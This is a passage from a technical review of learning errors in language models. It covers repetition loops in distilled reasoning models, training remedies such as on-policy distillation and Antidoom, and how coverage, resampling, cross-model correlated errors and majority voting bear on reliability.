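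In another of their experiments, they had a model give an answer, then added the word "Wait" to make it reconsider. In some cases, its chance of success rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, although in others it stayed the same or fell. If a model solves a problem after a small prompt to reconsider, it had enough capacity to solve it but was too unlikely to reach the solution unprompted. The extra rounds also gave the model more room to reason, so the added word may not account for all of the improvement.

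### Loops in failed solutions

Wolf and colleagues (2026) also found that loops are common in failed reasoning. They looked only at wrong solutions to the 2025 AIME and counted those that kept resuming from a step the model had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, the share was 83% for the R1-distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 52% at 7 billion and 44% at 14 billion. With nucleus sampling, the shares were 48%, 38% and 28%.

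These figures leave out the problems each model solved, so they cannot be compared with the looping rates for all answers. Larger models solve more of the easy problems, so their failures come from a harder set, where we would expect more looping. Even so, their failures contained fewer loops.

*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) found loops in a very different task, reviewing stories against 14 criteria. In six runs with reasoning, 3,551 of 4,007 failures (89%) contained loops of repeated meaning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the looping rate from 14.5% to 4.5%, but slightly reduced the agreement between the models' scores and the reference scores.

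About 96% of the loops occurred on just three criteria, all involving listing things. The pattern was similar across model families, so a flaw peculiar to one network would not explain it. The same step may be hard for all the models, or they may have learned to loop from similar training text. Some evidence points to the training text. Models trained on scores and reviews alone finished nearly all of their answers, while those also trained on written-out reasoning failed more often. However, the added reasoning also makes the task longer and gives the models more to get wrong.

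A model can cycle between steps without being stuck in a loop of this kind. *TRACES* (2026) labels each step of a solution by type, such as constructing an answer or checking it. On a set of school competition problems, incorrect solutions alternated between constructing and checking more often than correct ones. Their sequences of steps were also more varied, so the models were trying different things rather than repeating one. This alternation may be a response to difficulty rather than the cause of failure, and a developer who cut off every solution that showed it would also lose some that were about to succeed.

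### Choosing a test

No single test identifies the cause of a failure, but several together can narrow it down. Changing the decoding rule is usually a good first test because it takes little compute. So is comparing the model's scores for a good and a bad output, if a good one is known. Tests that require new training runs take the most compute, but they are the only ones in the table that can distinguish a capacity problem from an optimization problem.

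| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the decoding rule | Decoding as the only cause, if the failure persists under every reasonable setting | If the failure disappears, a learning error may remain and make answers longer |
| Inspect the training data | Direct copying, if the failure is much rarer in the data than in the output | Rare examples that strengthen a loop, and habits from earlier training |
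| Compare with the teacher, using the same decoding | Any cause that would affect a perfect copy equally | The size of the error and its source |
| Let both models continue from the same prefix | A text that leaves no way forward | Whether the training set covered such text, and whether the student is too small |
| Compare the fit on training examples and on new text from the teacher | Too few examples as the main cause, if the fit is equally poor on both | Whether capacity or optimization is to blame |
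| Change only the model's size | Capacity as the main limit, if a larger model does no better | If it does better, it may simply be easier to train |
| Change only the amount of data | A general shortage of examples, if more do not help | Whether the new examples covered the hard step |
| Change only the training time or method | Capacity as the main limit, if the same network improves greatly | If it does not improve, another method still might |

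Greedy decoding is part of the reason OpenThinker3-1.5B loops, because raising the temperature removes most of the loops. It can't be the whole reason, because the teacher, QwQ-32B, rarely loops under greedy decoding. This also makes it unlikely that the student copied the loops directly from its training data, though only a count could rule out a small number of looping examples. In the prefix tests, the teacher could usually make progress from the student's partial solutions.

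The next step would be to measure the fit, which Pipis and colleagues did not do. The parameters of the teacher, QwQ-32B, are public, so researchers can have it write answers at temperature 1 and compute log p − log q for every token, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The average estimates the divergence directly, whereas an ordinary loss is hard to interpret because it also includes the teacher's unknown entropy. They would do this both for questions from the training set, using the original answers if the sampling settings are known, and for similar new questions.

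If the average is 0.05 nats per token on the training answers and 0.20 on new ones, the student has fitted its examples much better than the distribution they came from, and more examples should help. If the average is 0.20 on both, the student has not fitted even the text it saw five times, and limited capacity or poor optimization is more likely. Errors at a few decisive steps may barely change the average, so the researchers should also look separately at the tokens just before loops begin.

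Existing results only hint at how the remaining tests would turn out. OpenThinker3-7B loops less than the 1.5-billion-parameter student, which is consistent with a capacity limit, but a larger network may also be easier to train. Guha and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they added examples, so a shortage of data may still have been limiting their models. However, they measured accuracy rather than looping, and did so in a 7-billion-parameter model.

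To tell whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model loops because of limited capacity or poor optimization, someone would have to retrain it on the same examples, for longer or with a different training signal. If its looping rate fell close to 4% and its answers got no worse, the network was large enough to avoid most of the loops. If the rate stayed near 30%, limited capacity would be more plausible, but as with the failed multiplication network, a better training method might still succeed.

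## Training changes that reduce learning errors

Retraining a model can fix looping and also test an explanation for it. If a model loops because of what it learned, changing its training should reduce the looping at the same decoding settings. But less looping doesn't always mean that the learned model q has moved closer to the training distribution p. Developers can also reduce looping by changing p, for instance by deleting repetitive examples, or by training the model to avoid repetition regardless of what p contains. The evidence for a learning error is strongest when p stays the same, q moves closer to it, and the looping stops.

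### Penalties and cleaner data

Researchers tried to train repetition out of language models before reasoning models existed. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced one method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2020). It adds a penalty to the usual loss at each position:

−log q(x) − α · Σ_c log(1 − q(c))

Here x is the token that came next, and the sum covers every other token c already in the context. The number α sets the weight of the penalty.

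Suppose a text repeats an earlier word at some position 30% of the time and otherwise continues with one new word. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives the repeated word a probability of 0.3. With the penalty at α = 1, the loss is lowest at 0.3/(0.3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 0.18. The penalty can therefore offset a model's tendency to overestimate repeats, but it would move a model away from p if the model had already learned p perfectly.

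*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) attributes repetitive output to repetition in the training data. Models repeated themselves more when their training text contained more repetition, and blocking attention to some of the repeated words during training reduced the problem. Pipis and colleagues add that looping became less severe as developers improved their instruction data and built larger models, but returned with reasoning models.

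Removing repetition from the training data changes p, so it works best when the model learned to repeat itself from that data. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral filtered out examples with excessive repetition when training its smallest reasoning model, which has three billion parameters. After ordinary training on the remaining text, the model still repeated itself and sometimes never stopped generating.

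Mistral then switched to logit distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives one token a 70% probability and another 30%, the student receives both numbers, whereas a written example contains only one of the tokens. The model became less wordy, and its later reinforcement learning became more stable. This fits the learning-error explanation, because more information about the teacher should reduce estimation error. But Mistral doesn't report looping rates, and the new teacher's probabilities may not match the process that produced the original examples.

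### Changing the prediction task

The star graph allows a cleaner test because researchers can keep the same examples and change only what the model has to predict. The obstacle in this task is a shortcut in which the model copies each later node from the list of connections.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried a method they call teacherless training. They replaced the nodes of the correct path in the model's input with a dummy symbol, but still trained the model to predict the whole path. The model then has no earlier node to copy from, so the shortcut stops working and the later nodes keep contributing to the training signal. Models trained this way learned to find the path on some of the easier graphs, but on others they could not fit even the training examples.

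Teacherless training suits tasks with one right answer. Suppose an office's notices say "Monday morning" 70% of the time and "Tuesday afternoon" 30% of the time. A model that has to predict both words without seeing either would write "Monday afternoon" 21% of the time, although no notice says that. The random walks that Pipis and colleagues used to study looping would cause the same problem, since each move depends on where the walk has already gone.

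Hu and colleagues avoided this problem with the belief state transformer, the model that solved the star graph. It reads the beginning of a text with one network and the end with another, and learns to predict both the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. There are about 5,000 ways to choose a beginning and an end from a 100-token text, so each example provides much more training signal. On the star graph, predicting the token that precedes the end means working from the goal back towards the centre, the direction ordinary models learn easily.

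Both methods leave p unchanged, and where they succeed, they remove the failure under greedy decoding. This is strong evidence that the original failure was a learning error. By the same reasoning, a belief state transformer trained on the random walks should not loop, but Pipis and colleagues did not train one.

Other remedies make the examples easier to learn. Frydenlund's models learned small graphs when the training paths ended at random nodes. The margin variant, in which the walks favour untried arms, is another such remedy because it changes p. For real reasoning models, Pipis and colleagues propose adding brief hints to a teacher's solutions where the student's loss is high. On the star graph, a hint might be the path written backwards from the goal.

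They have not tested this proposal. One difficulty is that a high loss doesn't always mark a hard step. Even a perfect model of the office notices has a loss of 1.2 nats whenever the next word is "Tuesday". Subtracting the teacher's loss from the student's would better show where the student needs help.

### Teacher feedback on the student's own text

On-policy distillation has the student write its own answers instead of copying the teacher's, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) points out, this changes which contexts receive supervision. A common form of the loss is:

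L = E_{h∼q}[KL(q(·|h) ‖ p(·|h))]

Here q is the student, p is the teacher, and the context h is the question plus whatever the student has generated so far. The ordinary loss averages KL(p‖q) over the teacher's contexts, so this version changes both the contexts and the direction of the divergence. The reversed divergence, KL(q‖p), is large wherever the student gives probability to something to which the teacher gives very low probability.

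The reversal can make a student that can't tell the options apart jump back more often. In the star graph with five arms and exploration, the teacher gives the correct arm 0.5, each wrong arm 0.05 and the jump back 0.3. A student that can't tell the arms apart minimises the ordinary loss by giving each arm 0.14 and the jump back 0.3. It minimises the reversed divergence by making each probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities across the five possible correct arms, which gives each arm 0.11 and the jump back 0.43. Without exploration, the teacher gives wrong arms no probability, and the best such student always jumps back. On-policy distillation can therefore help with a hard step only if it also teaches the student to tell the options apart.

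On-policy distillation has produced good results on reasoning tests with little compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, in which the method reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a replication that also matched reinforcement learning with a fraction of the compute. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes using the method to train a model for personal devices to recover when its output drifts. These results cover accuracy and compute but don't include looping rates.

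*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition in a successful training run and in one that failed badly. The table gives percentages of answers to AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, before | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0 |
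| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, after | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

In the successful run, the teacher was a version of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation raised the student's accuracy almost to the teacher's by making good solutions more likely, but the student didn't learn to solve any problem that it couldn't already solve within 1,024 attempts before distillation. Neither model had severe repetition at the start, so this run didn't test whether the method cures it.

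In the failed run, the training loss converged as smoothly as in the successful one, yet the student's answers became far more repetitive. The teacher never repeated itself in its own answers, but Cui and colleagues found that even before training, its feedback favoured the student's longest and most repetitive answers.

A student model can match its teacher very well inside repetitive loops that the teacher would never have entered, because of how the loss scores each token. The score is log p − log q, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Averaged over the student's choices in a given context, it equals minus the divergence between the two models, so it can't be above zero. Inside a loop, both models are nearly certain of the next token, and the average score is close to that maximum.

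Other experiments confirm that teachers are poor at getting students out of loops. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher took over students' answers 200 tokens after they began to repeat. Under greedy decoding, it continued the repetition in 93% of cases. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports more generally that as answers get longer, a teacher's predictions on a student's text drift further from its predictions on its own text.

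Cui and colleagues tried two remedies without changing the teacher. The first ignored any answer that reached the length limit. This left only about 10% of the answers to learn from, but the student recovered from the collapse, and its average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. The second started with a student that had already learned from written examples. That student never developed the problem and reached 16.4%. On-policy distillation aims to bring the student closer to its teacher, but it seems to need a student that already writes mostly sound answers.

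### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize reward rather than to match its original training distribution p, so if the model loops less afterward, that doesn't show it has moved closer to p.

Pipis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not reduce looping in the one pair of models they could compare. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its greedy answers, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some further reinforcement learning, looped in 45%. They argue that reinforcement learning may share the problems of distillation. Roughly, it trains a model on the best of several of its own attempts, and some steps in those attempts may still be hard for the model to learn.

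The Phi-4 pair is a weak test, though, because the study had effectively about 60 observations per model, too few to detect a change of several points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also describes very light training, with only 90 updates on about 6,000 mathematics problems.

The reward in that training already included a small penalty for repetition, with a weight of 1/13 compared with 8/13 for accuracy. An answer that never finished got an accuracy score of −0.5, the same as a long wrong answer that finished. For a loop of five or more words, the repetition penalty could subtract at most another 0.08 from the total, whereas a correct answer scored at least 0.62 more than a wrong one. The penalty therefore had little influence when a group of attempts included some correct ones. Reinforcement learning also needs varied attempts, so developers usually sample them at temperatures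 where loops are rarer, which leaves training with fewer loops to penalise.

Other evidence is more favourable to reinforcement learning. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found far more repetition in models trained on written reasoning than in models trained by reinforcement learning. But it compared different models, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects a model that already loops.

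Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a company announcement from January 2026, reports how often a small model looped at different stages of training. Learning from worked solutions barely reduced looping, from 15.74% of test prompts to 14.98%. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, the developers generated five sampled answers and one greedy answer, and if one looped, they used it as the rejected answer. This lowered the looping rate to 4.32%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated sequences then lowered it to 0.36%.

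These results show that later training can remove nearly all of a model's loops. It is unclear whether rewarding correct answers alone would have been enough, because both successful stages also penalized repetition directly. The developers also tried on-policy distillation and saw no significant benefit in early tests.

Penalizing repetition can also reduce accuracy. In *HAPO* (2025), researchers subtracted from the reward the share of an answer's tokens that belonged to repeated three-token sequences. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three mathematics tests. The researchers suspect the penalty was too strong. Short sequences recur in any algebra, so a penalty like this also lowers the reward for sound work.

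A model sometimes states the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the whole attempt as a failure. The method in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the part that led to the right answer and penalises the part that led away from it. Adding this method to two standard algorithms raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5% with one and from 58.1% to 59.5% with the other. The gain was larger for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, from 45.4% to 49.5%. That model often loops after it has found the answer, so less looping may account for some of the gain, but Lee and colleagues did not report its looping rate.

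### Antidoom

Liquid AI later developed Antidoom, a method that targets only the token where a loop begins. The company's July 2026 post, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, describes the method, and all the results come from the company itself.

The developers have the model answer difficult prompts at a low temperature and look for passages that repeat at least four times. In each loop, they find the first token of the first repeat. Common ones were " the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait"; in one model, " the" started 11% of the loops. They then take up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's likely tokens at that position. Training raises the scores of these alternatives above that of the token that started the loop, while an extra term in the loss keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

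The method reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B. Looping under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. The whole process took about ten GPU-hours for the LFM model, most of them spent collecting the loops.

Both models also scored higher on standard tests. Liquid AI attributes the LFM model's improvement entirely to reduced looping, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming. Before the training, that model's scores rose with temperature. Afterwards, it did best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse at a temperature of 1. This suggests that high temperature had helped it mainly by breaking loops, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues' view that temperature is a stopgap.

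Antidoom isn't designed to bring the model closer to its training distribution. It takes the alternatives from the model itself, without checking whether a teacher would have chosen them. On the star graph without exploration, suppose that similar training cut the student's probability of jumping back from 0.3 to 0.01 and shared the difference equally among the five arms. Greedy decoding would then enter an arm instead of looping, but it would enter the right one only a fifth of the time. The divergence from the teacher at the root would rise from 1.13 to 1.90 nats. Antidoom can still improve test scores because real models can often continue correctly once training stops them from going back.

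Antidoom shows that a small change to the model's probabilities at the start of a loop is often enough to prevent the loop at the same decoding settings. It is limited as a test of what causes looping, because it doesn't show why those probabilities were wrong or whether they differed from the training distribution.

Liquid AI stops this training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose loops that start with other tokens, so the developers sometimes repeat the process. *DeLoop* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, using DPO to make a repeated action less likely than a different one in the same situation.

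*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that repeated itself in 46% of its answers. Running DPO on only 218 pairs of answers increased the repetition. Other training reduced it, but reducing it further also suppressed the model's reasoning.

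## What learning errors mean for reliability

Most people who rely on a language model cannot retrain it. They may know how it scored on a test, and they can ask it the same question twice or ask another model. These checks catch only some learning errors.

### Rare steps and coverage

A large error at a rare step barely changes a model's average loss, and an ordinary test can miss it. For example, if a model always fails in a situation that comes up once in a thousand requests, a test of 300 random requests has only a 26% chance of including that situation. Over a million requests, the model will fail about 1,000 times. Testing a teacher model doesn't replace testing the student trained to copy it, because the student can be accurate overall without matching the teacher closely.

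Whether repeated attempts can make up for an error depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = P_{y∼p}[p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N]

Here x is a question, y is a complete answer from the training distribution p, and N is the number of attempts the model gets. The formula gives the share of answers that the learned model q makes at least N times less likely than p does, so a low value is good.

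Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in coverage. Suppose every question has one right answer, which p always gives. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of questions and 1/1,024 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 0.693 nats per answer.

| Attempts per question | Model A is right at least once | Model B is right at least once |
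|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90.9% |

Model B is the better choice for someone who has to use the first answer, while Model A is better for someone who can check answers and keep a right one. With N = 10, the coverage profile is 0 for Model A and 10% for Model B.

The divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q), and the coverage profile describes how often that ratio is very large. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL(p‖q)/ln(N/e) for N above e. With N = 1,024, this bound is 11.7% for both models. The actual value of Cov_N is 10% for Model B and zero for Model A.

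Coverage also provably determines, up to constant factors, how well best-of-N sampling works. In this method, a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best one. The result assumes that the training distribution contains good answers to the task. In an experiment with a graph task, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage better predicted whether at least one attempt would succeed. The version of a model with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one for repeated attempts.

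On the original star graph, a student that cannot tell five arms apart gives the correct arm a probability of 0.2, while a perfect learner would give it 1. A few extra attempts make up for one such decision. But if a solution contains ten such decisions, the student is about ten million times less likely than a perfect learner to get them all right.

Coverage is hard to measure outside distillation, because calculating it requires p. It is also an average over questions, so it can hide a rare failure, as the loss can. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is "yes" and the training examples happen to contain only "no". A model that copies the observed frequencies gives "yes" a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001, even if "yes" was the answer that would have prevented an accident.

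### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Asking a model the same question many times shows whether it keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated answers to split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

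Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers per question. The answers differed because of random sampling and, on the knowledge tests, because the prompts contained different worked examples. The results therefore describe how one trained model's answers vary, not how much the model would change if it were retrained.

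The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. Some also fixed bugs in real software. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers of several sizes to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step.

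Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Giving models a larger reasoning budget lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller.

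The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though that trend was noisy. In the minimisation task, larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance.

Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduced the variance but not the bias. With o4-mini on the science questions, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E of its original value. If variance makes up 80% of the error and bias makes up the other 20%, averaging eight answers removes 70% of the total error, but averaging more answers never removes the 20% due to bias.

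### Objections to the measure

Error-incoherence is easy to misread because it can differ widely between equally consistent models. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability r and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. In the version of the formula based on squared error, bias² is 2(1 − r)² and variance is 2r(1 − r). The total is 2(1 − r), so the share from variance is r, the model's accuracy. A model that is right 10% of the time therefore scores 0.1 and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9, even though each gives its usual answer 90% of the time.

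In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) similarly objected that a model with tiny variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. RobertM also argued that the results on model size were, on balance, evidence against the claim that larger models are more incoherent. A respondent for the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

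Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He pointed out that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. These were the minimisation task and a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations, so neither is direct evidence about language models in ordinary use. His defence of the link between error-incoherence and task length is stronger, because that link appeared in every setting.

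*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions what causes the link between long reasoning and inconsistent answers. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, so the difference between long and short answers could come from the questions rather than the models. Even if so, a user can still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning that another attempt might give a different answer.

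*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent failures come in three kinds, which need different remedies. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. It predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but does not test this.

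In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that answers can also vary without any mistake, when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions that leave little room for either explanation, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They collected 20 answers to each question from each model and had another model sort them into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size.

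### How a learning error can cause inconsistency

Variance, like bias, can result from a model's failure to learn. The student that gives each arm of a star graph a probability of 0.2 answers inconsistently because it has not learned to find the correct arm. Its total squared error is 1.6, half from bias and half from variance.

Suppose researchers retrain this student many times and every copy learns the same five probabilities. If they compare those probabilities directly, the copies do not vary, so the whole error is bias. Greedy decoding can also turn the error into pure bias if one wrong arm has a slight lead. The learned model is essentially the same in each case, and only the source of variation has changed.

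A model's answers can also vary without any learning error. A perfect model of the office notices writes "Monday" in some samples and "Tuesday" in others. To find out whether inconsistency comes from a learning error, one has to compare the model's answers with the training distribution in the same context. *The Hot Mess of AI* does not make that comparison.

Graham and colleagues found that further training made one model clearly less consistent. When they asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself, all 20 answers gave the same position. After it was fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws, its answers described five incompatible identities. Across all the questions, the fine-tuned model gave the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. It is unclear whether this counts as a learning error, because the fine-tuning examples contained only code and did not define a right answer to questions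 about identity. But the inconsistency came from training, not from a fixed amount of noise that every model has.

The distinction affects which remedy works. Averaging many of the star-graph student's answers removes the variance but leaves a five-way tie, with the correct arm still at a probability of 0.2. Checking each attempt works much better, because the chance that at least one is correct rises to 67% after five attempts, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

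### Errors that persist when you ask again

Some errors remain after resampling because the model makes them nearly every time. Potash found such errors when he compared models' direct estimates of a probability with the figures their other answers imply. In one item, the chance that a newspaper is careful is 0.258. A textile plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

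The table gives the discrepancies between the two estimates in log-odds. For probabilities near 50%, a discrepancy of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent part, which does not depend on the wording of the question, can be larger than the average because it gives more weight to large discrepancies.

| Model | Average discrepancy | Persistent part (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
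|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

For four of the models, the interval for the persistent part excludes zero. The intervals are wide because they come from only 83 repeated tests. In those four models, the persistent discrepancies mostly differed from item to item, so a fixed correction to every answer would not remove them. The two most consistent models reasoned the least, and when rewording a question made a model reason for longer, its answers were no more consistent.

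The discrepancy can still serve as a warning. When a model's two estimates differed by more than 0.5, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they differed by 0.1 or less. A user can run this check without knowing the right answer, but it cannot detect errors when a model's answers are all wrong but consistent with each other.

One test item asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if technicians charged them all slowly, or all fast. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made the mistake of giving the share among batteries that technicians had actually charged that way, ignoring that older and newer production lines had received different treatment. DeepSeek did this for slow charging and GLM for fast charging, so comparing their answers would have exposed both errors. Comparing models often works less well, because they tend to give the same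 wrong answers.

### Shared mistakes and majority votes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a set with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

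Some agreement on wrong answers is unsurprising, because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible. A mistake in the answer key can also make several good models appear to share an error. But *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports striking agreement on another multiple-choice test. All 37 models failed on 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions. On one of these, every model chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did.

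Shared errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge usually overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

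FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the rates are 10% and 5% and the errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both models. If the model with the 10% rate also accepts every false claim that the other accepts, the share is 5%.

Shared errors also limit majority voting. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Their errors could all be independent, or 3% of the questions could mislead every model, with the remaining errors independent. In the second case, the correlation between two models' errors is 0.28, close to the 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured in models' text answers.

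| Models voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.0% |

Adding models drives the error rate towards zero when their errors are independent, but shared errors keep it from ever falling below 3%. Nine models that share errors do hardly better than a smaller group. This fits a result cited by Gorbett and colleagues, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

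No vote, and no system that picks the best model for each question, can succeed when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that this happened on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. It never happened on 130 graduate-level science questions, so the true rate for such questions is probably below 3%. The paper also explains that correlations between pairs of models do not determine this rate, because groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail together.

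Choosing models from different families has limited benefit. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, doing so lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

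Voting can even increase error when models share a bias. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and their ratings were often higher for classes whose pupils learned less. Combining the ratings, including by unanimous vote, widened the mismatch with pupils' learning. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models' common pretraining is the cause, since ordinary classroom talk is largely absent from the internet. If so, the models extrapolate to this unfamiliar kind of text in similar ways.

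### Choosing a remedy

Resampling one model and taking the most common answer works when the right answer is the model's most likely answer. On a yes-or-no question, a vote among nine samples is right 73% of the time if the model answers correctly 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if it answers correctly 40% of the time. A user cannot tell from the vote alone which case applies. Voting across different models is more likely to correct one model's persistent errors, provided the others do not share them.

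If someone can check answers reliably, the right answer doesn't have to be the most common one, only likely enough to appear among the attempts, which is why coverage matters. A software test or proof checker can reject a wrong answer even if it is the one every model gives most often. Where possible, the check should come before any irreversible action because, as Hägele and colleagues note, an agent usually cannot reset the world and try again.

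Checking intermediate steps can also save a lot of work, because errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a solution requires ten decisions like the one at the root of the star graph, each with five options that the model cannot tell apart. The model needs about 50 attempts on average if it can check each decision before making the next, but about 9.8 million if it can check only finished solutions.

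Retraining is the better remedy when the same failure recurs, or when the right answer is too unlikely to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts. It requires a training signal that addresses the cause. If many models make a mistake because they learned from similar text, more training on that text is unlikely to correct it. Narrow retraining can also damage behaviour elsewhere, as it did in the model that claimed five identities. In a few trials with other fine-tuned models, Graham and colleagues restored normal consistency by mixing ordinary examples into the training data.

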